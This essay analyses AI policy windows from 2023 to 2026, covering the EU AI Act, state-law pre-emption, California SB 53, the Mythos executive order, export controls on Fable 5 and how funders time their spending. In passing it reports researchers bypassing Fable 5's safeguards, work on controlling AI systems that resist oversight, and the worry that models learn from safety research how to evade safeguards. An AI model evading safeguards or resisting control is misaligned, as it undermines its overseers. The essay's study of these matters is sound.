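
Leicht would rather have used the window to build, fund and protect institutions. The new AI safety institutes had gained expertise and respect without provoking much resistance, and politicians would listen to their recommendations when a later window opened. Foundations can argue for this kind of capacity building inside government, but they can't pay for it directly.

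The argument depends on a later window opening and on AI becoming dangerous gradually enough to give politicians some warning. Leicht accepts that anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder for binding rules.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union did adopt a binding law, the AI Act, on 13 June 2024, but the Commission had proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The original proposal addressed the use of AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, policing and credit, and put stricter duties on riskier uses. This approach suited software built for one purpose but was harder to apply to a general-purpose model that could write a poem or screen job applicants.

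ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The bill was still under negotiation, so legislators could change it. Tech Policy Press has published a defence of the result on the grounds that European institutions adapted the bill to a new technology, wrote separate rules for general-purpose AI and created bodies that could refine them. The idea of such rules slightly predated the alarm, since the negotiating position that national governments agreed within a week of ChatGPT's release already included provisions on general-purpose AI.

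In Kingdon's terms, advocates of rules for advanced models found a decision already under way and attached their proposal to it. The legislative process took more than three years, but their opening lasted only about one, until negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. They also had to accept the rest of the bill. Leicht points out that when the act seemed likely to fail at the last minute, safety advocates helped save it and became associated with provisions that industry and right-wing parties disliked.

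Decisions continued after the law passed. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later. The EU has also amended the act through a 2026 regulation, listed as the "AI Omnibus" in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance. An organisation that missed the 2023 negotiations could still work on technical standards, enforcement or the amendment, though it could no longer easily change the act's basic design.

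In *Explaining Digital Regulation through the Multiple Streams Framework*, Decker uses interviews and official documents to study this law and two others on digital markets and services. Decker cautions against simply looking for European equivalents of American institutions, because many public and private bodies share the power to make EU policy. The act is therefore a useful contrast with the American episodes but a poor guide to how long an American bill would take.

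### 2025: an opening for opponents of state AI laws

In 2025 the people best placed to use an opening in Congress wanted less regulation. With Congress deadlocked, states had begun to write their own AI laws, and companies complained about following fifty sets of rules. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, and were determined to pass a budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws and passed the bill on 22 May.

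All three streams seemed to favour the ban. It addressed a problem that companies could describe simply, the text was ready, and it was part of a bill that the president wanted badly. But Republican governors and attorneys general defended their states' powers, and some senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and musicians' voices. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

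An idea similar to the ban returned in an executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), the order let the attorney general sue states over their AI laws and revived funding restrictions like those dropped from the budget bill. The White House had delayed an earlier draft after the press published it and members of Congress, including Republicans, objected (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The final order also told White House advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would override state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought the states were certain to challenge any concrete steps to carry out the order.

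In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years. It would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

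Within thirteen months, the same proposal had appeared as a ten-year ban, a five-year compromise, an executive order and a three-year suspension. Kingdon would have expected this persistence. Safety advocates also have to prepare for such openings, though their aim is to stop or amend a proposal rather than pass one.

#### California tries again

California passed a law regulating the most advanced AI models, which Congress had not done. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate them. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then put forward SB 53, a narrower bill that drew on the experts' report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

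SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. Anthropic supported SB 53.

This window opened without a disaster. Californian legislators had already accepted the problem in 2024, the experts' report gave the proposal more authority, and the Senate's vote against the federal ban removed an immediate threat to state laws. Most of the work on the policy stream had been done during the campaign for SB 1047, which was therefore of some use even after the veto. The campaign had made opponents, as Leicht and Berger both observed, but through it legislators had become familiar with the subject and the bill's author had learned what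 the governor would refuse to sign.

Leicht was still partly right to expect stronger opposition. In August 2025, technology investors and executives announced a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. The opposition was better organised than in 2024, but it didn't stop a weaker bill.

### 2026: from a voluntary order to export controls

The next policy window opened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses better than nearly all human experts. This kind of capability had been missing in 2022. Officials now had a real example of an AI system that could help with major cyberattacks.

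The politics stream was less settled. The Trump administration had promised to keep regulation off AI companies, and the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described it as caught between that promise and the recognition that it had to get involved. In late May the White House seemed ready to sign an executive order and had invited leading AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the event. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). An observer in the last days of May could reasonably have thought the policy window had closed.

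The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release.

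Officials already had experience with testing models before release. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic mentions nearly two years of earlier cooperation with the government on it. Some of that work had gone through the American AI safety institute, which the Trump administration kept but renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute therefore outlasted the Biden order that had given it much of its work, which supports Leicht's advice to build institutions.

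But most of the power over the new framework went to the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency rather than the institute. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had only a consulting role through the commerce secretary. Baumgartner and Jones would expect something like this, because once officials saw advanced AI as a cybersecurity problem, the security agencies had the best claim to it. Organisations that had prepared for biological weapons or loss of control now faced a framework that selected models by their hacking ability.

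Philanthropy's own preparation was uneven. Founders Pledge found that when Anthropic released Mythos, dozens of AI safety and governance groups separately tracked the news, debated whether to respond and wrote statements. They duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted each other in public. Founders Pledge therefore gave Future Matters a grant to run standing coordination groups.

#### Eighteen days of controls

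On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a new model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to both, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

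The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the model had gone offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration.

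The Commerce Department needed no new proposal or vote, and it faced hardly any veto points. It used a power designed mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, which fits Hemesath and Wenzelburger's idea that officials facing an unfamiliar problem may borrow a measure from another field. An advocate with a drafted bill would have had no obvious moment to offer it, but someone officials already trusted could have called them that week.

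The controls affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it didn't get approval for a broad launch until July. Adam Conner discusses these events together in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects that the executive branch decides in secret, without a law that sets out its powers or lets a company appeal. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and didn't publish it. As of 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) appeared in the legal publication Lawfare, outsiders still didn't know which models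 the framework covered.

If Conner is right, the United States acquired a form of licensing three years after Congress declined to pass a licensing law. That is a large change in a short time, as punctuated equilibrium would predict. But it isn't clear how long the system will last, because it was created without a law, so an administration could drop it without going to Congress.

#### Congress after June

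In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in September. Conner mentions two early attempts to deal with the powers the administration had taken on, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In 2023, by contrast, members of Congress had been asking experts what a law might contain.

The November 2026 midterms also changed the politics stream, with Democrats set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note that AI was rarely the main campaign issue, but they think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The election was one of Kingdon's scheduled openings, though nobody could have known its result years in advance.

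### What Coefficient Giving meant by a narrow window

When funders talked about urgency in these years, they did not always mean legislation. In October 2025, after the Senate had rejected the ban on state laws and Newsom had signed SB 53, Coefficient Giving wrote of "a narrow window of opportunity for philanthropic funding to make a leveraged difference". It introduced the phrase with evidence about the technology, including AI models that had reached company risk thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. The reasons that followed were about donors:

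- Good Ventures, its main funder, turns down some promising grants. For example, it may not be a good match for conservative groups that work on AI policy.
- Policy organisations benefit from having several funders, and particularly from funders who share their politics or come from their region.
- Other donors can correct Coefficient's mistakes.
- The field has little money. Coefficient estimated that philanthropy spent about 20 times as much on climate change.

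For these reasons, Coefficient believed it could usually offer other donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding. Part of the advantage is that if an organisation wants no more than half its budget to come from Good Ventures, every dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

This window could be open while Congress is doing nothing, and other donors could close it even during a busy legislative session. Once a conservative think tank has enough conservative funders, another such funder adds much less. The two kinds of window are connected in policy work, because a group funded by only one side of politics may have trouble getting policymakers to listen when the other side takes power. A donor who broadens the group's funding in a quiet year is building capacity for a later political opening.

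### Four reasons for the pace of 2026

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient had not planned this increase long in advance. In March 2026, Berger had warned in its annual letter that AI grants might not rise dramatically that year, because the organisation cared more about being able to grow in 2027 and 2028.

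Some of this money will fund several years of work. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may resist it, received more than $70 million for two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million for three. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems do what people intend. These grants pay for research and staff, not for campaigns to pass a bill. A billion-dollar year is therefore evidence that Coefficient thinks time is short, but not that it is counting on a particular opening in Congress.

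Coefficient gave several reasons for moving faster, and they have different implications.

If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, work that finishes later could be useless. Berger wrote in March that people with short timelines had made much better predictions than he had. Of the funders' reasons for urgency, only this one involves a deadline, and AI developers rather than politicians determine when it falls.

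Organisations need time to turn money into experienced staff, and this matters much more if transformative AI is near. Suppose a new institute takes two years to become useful. If transformative AI is four years away, waiting a year to open cuts the institute's useful years from two to one, a loss of half. If transformative AI is 20 years away, the same delay cuts them from 18 to 17, a loss of about 6%.

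Coefficient expects the AI boom to produce a wave of new philanthropy, though it doesn't know how much or when. It wants organisations that can use the money well to exist before it arrives. The expected wave is also a reason to expect the donors' window of October 2025 to close, since money is scarce in 2026 but may be plentiful by 2028. The prospect of new donors would justify spending early even if transformative AI were decades away and Congress never passed an AI law.

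The last consideration, hedging, limits the other three. One team plans for the next few years, while the others choose work that could be useful over a range of dates. A funder that was sure of one short window would have no reason to keep the other teams.

Coefficient also changed how it makes decisions. A typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient once took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, less time than the Commerce Department took to reverse its controls on Fable 5. This speed matters for political openings as well as technical ones. Among the American episodes of 2025 and 2026, only California's left enough time for a foundation that takes six months to approve a grant to respond before the main decision.

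Some of the people these funders support give a specific deadline. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit whose tests Founders Pledge funds, reported in *AI in 2025* that speakers at a policy event in Washington had described a "critical 1,000-day window" (about two years and nine months) for setting up effective governance of AI. The speakers included a congressman, a New York legislator and think-tank staff, so the quote shows how advocates talk about timing, not how a foundation decides on its grants.

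### A window for defending what exists

Founders Pledge gave a more directly political reason for its $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the first half of 2026. It thought political support in Britain had weakened and that ministers could quickly dismantle the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which tests advanced models before release and had taken years to build. At the end of 2024, Leicht had considered Britain an exception because the new Labour government was mostly keeping its predecessor's commitments to AI safety.

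The grant pays for opinion polls, a press operation and coordinated messages across groups that favour AI safety. Founders Pledge reasons that defending the institute during this "narrow window" costs much less than rebuilding it later. If the institute survives, other countries may copy it.

This reverses the usual purpose of a policy window, because the funder wants the moment to pass without a large change. The grant is easier to justify because ministers set up the institute without an act of Parliament, so they could also close or shrink it without one. Existing policy usually survived in the 98 issues that Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed in Washington, but the institute would lack the protection that an American law gets from being hard to change.

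Founders Pledge doesn't name a theory in its explanation, so its reasoning only resembles Kingdon's. It also doesn't say how it knows that the vulnerable period will be short. If political support stays weak for years, the institute will need defending again after the $100,000 is spent, and the polls will be out of date.

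## Whether the theories support betting on one brief window

The funders' fifth premise, that only one window will matter for AI, has a greater effect on how they should spend their money than the other four. Neither Kingdon nor Baumgartner and Jones made this claim about any subject. Anyone defending it has to add an assumption to their theories, either about how politicians form opinions or about how soon transformative AI will arrive.

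### The case for a single decisive window

Institutions that governments create in a burst of attention can defend a policy for decades, as they did for nuclear power. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gives a reason the first burst might matter even if it produces no law. Many politicians have no settled view on AI until a shock makes them ask their staff for one. By the second shock, they have positions, and drafts and laws already exist. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He expects at most one such line for AI and therefore thinks it matters where it is built.

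A major law might also use up politicians' willingness to legislate. Teles predicted this for immigration in 2013, but the bill failed, so the prediction went untested. For AI, the danger would be a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Members of Congress could then tell voters that they had dealt with AI, and companies that had adjusted to the law would defend it.

The simplest argument for betting on one brief window is that AI timelines may be short. gabsherm points out that advocates for most causes can lose a vote, regroup and try again over several elections, because the danger stays about the same. AI may change too fast for that. According to Watney, researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will start to improve itself in a continuing loop within 12 to 24 months. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume that governments need years to build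 the institutions that could govern transformative AI, and so can't wait until it exists to start. If all of them are right, a government that starts building these institutions after the next crisis may finish too late.

These arguments support different bets. Leicht's Maginot Line and the worry about legislative appetite are reasons to win the first big policy fight, even if transformative AI is 30 years away. Short timelines are a reason to use any window that is open before transformative AI arrives, whether or not it is the first. If politicians made up their minds at the first shock, they may have done so after ChatGPT in 2023 or Mythos in April 2026, and a campaign in 2027 would come too late to shape their first impressions.

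### The case against

Observers of Congress have announced a closing or unrepeatable window several times. In August 2025, Kauffman's *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears* reported that policy veterans saw a rare alignment on AI and did not expect it to last. On 16 September 2026, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut". NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), published the same day, described new urgency among some members after warnings from industry leaders, but most members were leaving Washington that week until after the election. Two months later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) saw new hope for the light-touch law that the libertarian Cato Institute favours. Members of the new Congress wanted strict rules,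 but the president could veto them.

Each judgement may have been reasonable at the time. But a donor who spent everything in August 2025 would have had nothing left for the policy windows that opened in 2026.

However, later windows may also close without producing a law, which is a risk for a funder who passes up one chance because others will come. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares AI with privacy, on which Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a comprehensive national law while states have gone ahead with their own.

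Later openings can also undo what earlier ones produced. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission after 28 years. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, and the EU amended its AI Act about two years after adopting it. Defeat made the proposed ban on state AI laws harder to pass without concessions. After the Senate rejected it in July 2025, supporters tried to add a version to the annual defence bill. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* predicted that any new attempt would have to include some substantive federal AI policy to win enough Democratic senators. The June 2026 House draft that Kelley described would suspend state laws for only three years, giving Congress a scheduled reason to revisit the question.

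If governments can easily reverse a settlement, winning or losing it matters less. Premise 5 is therefore weakest for executive orders and strongest for laws that create agencies, and Congress has passed no such law for advanced AI.

Even where early wins last, a funder need not bet everything on a big one. In *tlevin's shortform*, tlevin thinks effective groups in Washington seek small wins that are hard to reverse and make the next request smaller, but admits knowing of little systematic evidence. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues instead that gradual coalition-building probably won't be enough, so advocates should prepare for a sharp shift in opinion, most likely after an AI disaster. Recent history gives some support to both views. California's SB 53 was a small win that followed a larger defeat, and a sudden alarm led to the federal export controls of June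 2026.

#### Picking the right window

A funder who accepts premise 5 still has to pick the right window. At the start of 2026, Leicht made a careful forecast in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*. Leicht expected deadlock until the November midterms, then a brief window for Congress early in 2027, which would close when presidential candidates began to campaign on AI, probably late that year. Leicht reasoned from the political calendar. Before the midterms, Democrats could expect better terms by waiting. Afterwards, few members of either party would want to be seen doing nothing. During the primaries, candidates would rather keep AI as a campaign issue than compromise on it.

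Congress did stay deadlocked, as Leicht expected. But Leicht also expected little else to happen in AI policy before the midterms, and so did not foresee June's executive order and export controls. Both followed new models, which nobody could have predicted from the political calendar. A funder who had saved all their money for early 2027 because of this forecast would have missed both policy changes.

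The forecast window has not yet opened, because the new Congress meets in January. Leicht expected Trump to sign whatever Congress agreed on, because a veto would embarrass Vice President JD Vance, a likely presidential candidate. Londono takes the threat of a veto more seriously. If Londono is right, only mild bills could become law during the window, and money spent campaigning for a strict one would be wasted even if the timing were right.

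### How the timeline changes the odds

The chance of getting more than one window depends heavily on the time left. As a hypothetical example, suppose that windows open at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The number that open in the *T* years left then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−rT)(1 + rT).

| Average rate | Time left | No window | Exactly one | Two or more |
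|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 3 years | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.5 a year | 15 years | under 0.1% | 0.4% | over 99% |
| 0.2 a year | 3 years | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.2 a year | 15 years | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Nobody has measured how often policy windows open for AI, and both of these rates are plausible. With 15 years left, premise 5 is probably false at either rate. With three years left, it is more likely than not that fewer than two windows will open, but at the lower rate the most likely number is zero. Short timelines alone are therefore not a reason to bet on a window, since they can equally be a reason to fund work that doesn't need one, such as technical research or better safety practices inside AI companies.

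When a window is already open, a funder needs to know the chance that at least one more will open. In this model, past windows don't affect future ones, so that chance over the next three years is 78% at the higher rate and 45% at the lower one.

#### Why the rate is probably not constant

Openings for AI policy seem to come close together. The executive order and the export controls of June 2026 were ten days apart. In July, a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, drew attention again. In *What should the EA community be doing now*, Leong (2026) thought the hack had blown the window "right open", and one person replied that it was the first AI development their mother had heard of. Leong warned that the attention would fade, as it had after ChatGPT, and that nobody knew how many more chances would come.

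An event can make the next one more likely to open a window, because journalists and officials are already paying attention. Suppose that windows always come in pairs, a few weeks apart, and that a pair begins on average once every four years. The average is still 0.5 windows a year. But over three years, the chance of no window rises from 22% to 47%, the chance of two or more rises from 44% to about 53%, and a lone window almost never happens. If windows cluster like this, a funder who sees one open should keep some money in reserve for the next few months, and a funder in a quiet period should expect it to continue.

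The rate can also fall after a window if a new law satisfies politicians. Four years of AI politics are too few to tell which effect is stronger.

### A worked choice between a campaign and capacity

The number of windows matters only because it affects what a funder should buy. Take an invented funder with 12 units of money and one window that is certainly open this year. The money can buy either of two things:

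- A campaign, which has a strength of 24 this year and none afterwards.
- Capacity, such as staff and contacts at an existing institute, which has a strength of 12 this year and loses 25% of it each year.

Success in a window is the square root of strength, so doubling strength raises success by only 41%. The square root represents diminishing returns, since the tenth meeting with a senator's staff usually achieves less than the first.

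This year the campaign scores √24 = 4.90 and capacity scores √12 = 3.46. If there is no other window, the campaign wins easily.

If a second window opens in year 3, capacity will have a strength of 12 × 0.75² = 6.75 and score 2.60, while the campaign will score nothing. Capacity scored 1.44 points less than the campaign in the first window, so it has the higher expected total if the chance of a second window is greater than 1.44/2.60, or about 55%.

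The 25% annual loss is a guess. Changing only that number moves the break-even point a long way:

| Capacity lost each year | Strength in year 3 | Score in year 3 | Break-even chance of a second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3.46 | 41% |
| 10% | 9.72 | 3.12 | 46% |
| 25% | 6.75 | 2.60 | 55% |
| 50% | 3 | 1.73 | 83% |

If capacity loses more than about 59% of its strength a year, the campaign is the better bet even when the second window is certain. Funders have some control over this loss. Watney warns that when one party becomes too closely tied to an idea, the other may define itself against it, and the next administration may gut the institutions it produced. An institute that both parties trust should therefore keep more of its strength through a change of president.

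#### When later windows can open in any year

The example so far allows a second window only in year 3. If more windows can open at random in any later year, and capacity again loses 25% a year, capacity is the better bet when the average number of windows per year exceeds a break-even rate. With one more year before the deadline, that rate is 0.48, or about one window every two years. It falls to 0.18 with three more years and to 0.07, or one window every 14 years, with fifteen.

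Short timelines weaken the case for capacity but don't necessarily defeat it. If windows open at a rate of 0.2 a year, capacity still narrowly beats the campaign with only three more years, although there is a 55% chance that no further window will open in that time.

That result holds only if the capacity is useful immediately. If the only other window came in year 3, a new institute that had no strength until then and the full 12 from then on would score at most 3.46, against the campaign's 4.90. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years has a much better case for expanding existing organisations than for founding new ones.

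#### Splitting the money

The funder could also split the money, spending 8 units on the campaign and 4 on capacity. If the two kinds of strength add up, this gives a strength of 16 + 4 = 20 this year, for a score of 4.47. In year 3 the remaining capacity has a strength of 2.25 and scores 1.5. The split beats spending everything on the campaign if the chance of a second window is above 28%, and it beats spending everything on capacity if that chance is below 92%. Putting all the money into one campaign therefore makes sense only if the funder is fairly sure that no second window is coming.

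Diminishing returns produce much of this result. If success rose in direct proportion to strength, the campaign would score 24, while capacity would score 12 this year and 6.75 in year 3, which together are less than 24 even if the second window is certain. Returns might not diminish when a bill is a vote or two short and a final push would pass it. Specific evidence of such a situation could justify a large bet on one window, but neither theory can provide that evidence.

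The example also assumes that winning a policy does good. A funder who shares Muehlhauser's doubts about which policies would help would have to subtract the expected harm from winning a bad one, and a stronger campaign would increase that expected harm too.

### Whether to wait for a crisis

People who work on AI risk argue more about whether a crisis will open a policy window for them than about how many windows there will be. The economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that the response then depends on which ideas are "lying around". *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* applies this to Washington, arguing that most policies that now seem too radical pass only when advocates exploit a crisis. It therefore recommends that advocates publish their predictions, keep a binder of proposals ready, and avoid wasting their reputation on pitches that come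 too early.

One commenter replied that the Trump administration had made radical changes without any obvious crisis. This is a good objection to Friedman but not to Kingdon, who thought elections also open policy windows. Another asked what advocates could do if no crisis came before it was too late. Having proposals ready would not help in that case.

Leicht gives several reasons to expect that problem. Safeguards may stop the small incidents that would have warned people, so that the first visible harm is very large. Near misses rarely make national news. Jobs may disappear too gradually to make headlines in any single month. If a disaster does happen, investigators may take years to work out that AI was involved, and by then politicians will have tightened cybersecurity or public health rules instead. A panic over a faked video could make AI a major issue for reasons that have little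 to do with catastrophe. Mass layoffs would bring unions and employers into the policy debate before AI safety experts.

In 2026, Mythos got officials' attention before any disaster, which counts against the idea that only actual harm gets their attention. But the resulting executive order focused on hacking, which fits Leicht's warning that a shock can draw attention to only part of the problem.

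Leicht still thinks policy groups should prepare. They should learn to identify AI's part in a disaster quickly, while people are still paying attention, and form alliances with groups that work on jobs or other present harms. Both build capacity that would be useful in more than one kind of crisis, which is an advantage if nobody knows which kind will come first.

#### The warning-shots exchange

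A "warning shot" is a smaller AI disaster that alerts people to the danger of a larger one. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, attacked the hope that a warning shot would bring AI safety advocates sudden and easy support. Elmore argued that people recognise such an event only if somebody has already taught them what it would mean, so the support advocates gain from it will be in proportion to the persuasion they did beforehand.

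Stefan Torges replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that political scientists had a "somewhat well-supported" account of such moments, and named punctuated equilibrium. Torges, who disclaimed any expertise, gave ChatGPT as an example of a shock that set off a burst of policymaking, although little of it lasted. Torges agreed that advocates need to do groundwork but was unsure what kind. The theory doesn't settle that, since Baumgartner and Jones explained why change comes in jumps and did not test which preparations work. (Torges's comment is an explicit use of the theory in a public discussion, and no evidence that it influenced a grant.)

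Another commenter, Jack_S, argued more specifically that if change comes in windows rather than through steady work, advocates should have finished proposals ready, build relationships before they need them, and avoid claims that would damage their credibility now but sound reasonable later. Elmore agreed with all of this and saw no conflict with the post. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that Elmore had criticised a weak version of the warning-shot idea. Elmore replied that educating people first *was* the strong version, and that nobody in AI safety seemed to be advocating it.

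The two sides ended up close to agreement on preparation, but public education and quiet work with officials require different spending. Kingdon's findings give each side some support. A disaster usually has to confirm an existing worry, as Elmore would expect, but specialists develop the proposals largely out of public view.

#### Positioning before the crisis

gabsherm thinks AI policy groups already have plenty of proposals and lack the standing to get them heard. The proposal behind the 2008 bank rescue was only three pages long. A group might do better with something that short, if the right congressional staff have already seen it, than with a longer report that they first receive during the crisis. The competition is formidable: gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

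One of gabsherm's own cases suggests that such preparation can produce results more than once. Over five years, the government carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations from the commission that shaped the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. A famous hack helped to pass that law, but most of the commission's influence came through other decisions.

*You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* recommends that every AI organisation choose the one to three crises it thinks most likely, write a more detailed plan that sets out exactly what each person would do, and update it twice a year. The memo dates from early 2026, and some readers told its author that plans based on it had helped them respond to the Hugging Face incident.

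One reader of the memo thought the big moment might already have come. Another said a real opening would look like the stock market crash of 1929, Pearl Harbor or Sputnik, and pointed out that the New Deal began three and a half years after the crash. That delay is a problem for the idea of a brief window. The New Deal also depended on the election of Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, which brought in a government that wanted it. An organisation that had spent everything in the winter of 1929 would have had no money left by then.

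Preparation can help bad policies as much as good ones. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* says that officials who already wanted to invade Iraq found it easier to argue for the invasion after the attacks of 11 September, even though they were wrong about Iraq's weapons.

### Political will or better institutions

The strongest recent call for urgency came in July 2026, soon after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a "brief window of attention" in which policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks. Its author believes that researchers already know of many useful safety measures that companies and governments aren't applying, so extra effort would do more good in advocacy than in research.

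The essay's author guesses from personal experience that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. The essay also reports that of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber" and one mentioned "takeover", and that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Word counts can't show what people believe, but together these figures make it plausible that many officials have not heard the argument.

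The author acknowledges a conflict of interest, since CeSIA does the kind of work the author wants others to fund. A commenter doubted that existing safety measures are good enough. The author replied that these measures would reduce the risks from current and near-term systems, and that people would find out where the measures fail by using them.

The essay makes a stronger case for spending early than for betting on a single window. Its author says that one conversation rarely changes anyone's mind, so policymakers have to hear the same message repeatedly from different people. That takes years and builds lasting contacts, so much of this advocacy is capacity building. The author also counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed very advanced AI or losing control of it, up from a handful in early 2023, a number that has doubled about every five and a half months. At that pace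 the count would exceed the total membership of Congress in under two years, so growth has to slow. But as long as the count keeps rising, advocates will have a better-informed audience each year.

Watney would be more cautious about what to ask those legislators for. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers mostly favoured including their own research in models' training text, so that the models would learn what people wanted from them. Many now favour leaving it out, because models can also learn from it how to get around safeguards. If Congress had made the earlier advice law in 2023 because it might never get another chance, advocates might now be trying to repeal that law.

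Watney's alternative is to pay for institutions that can notice such mistakes and correct them. Examples include independent auditors, a board to investigate AI accidents as the American transport safety board investigates plane crashes, and more expert staff for Congress. Watney estimates that CAISI, the government's testing centre, would need about $84 million a year to do everything that Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to it. CAISI doesn't have that money, which Watney blames more on inertia and low political interest than on opposition.

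One objection is that correcting mistakes takes time, and Watney concedes much of it. After Hiroshima, governments took 18 years to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and about 25 years to build the main institutions of nuclear control, and Watney expects there to be far less time for AI. Watney also accepts that some moments may call for decisive action, and that measures that look radical today may be sensible within a couple of years.

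To save time, Watney suggests building technical institutions outside government and attaching them to it later, or giving two or three organisations the same mission and different methods. Foundations could pay for either without waiting for Congress. Neither would help much if AI systems began to improve themselves within a year, because the new organisations would still be hiring. If self-improvement were five or more years away, the organisations would have time to learn from some of their mistakes.
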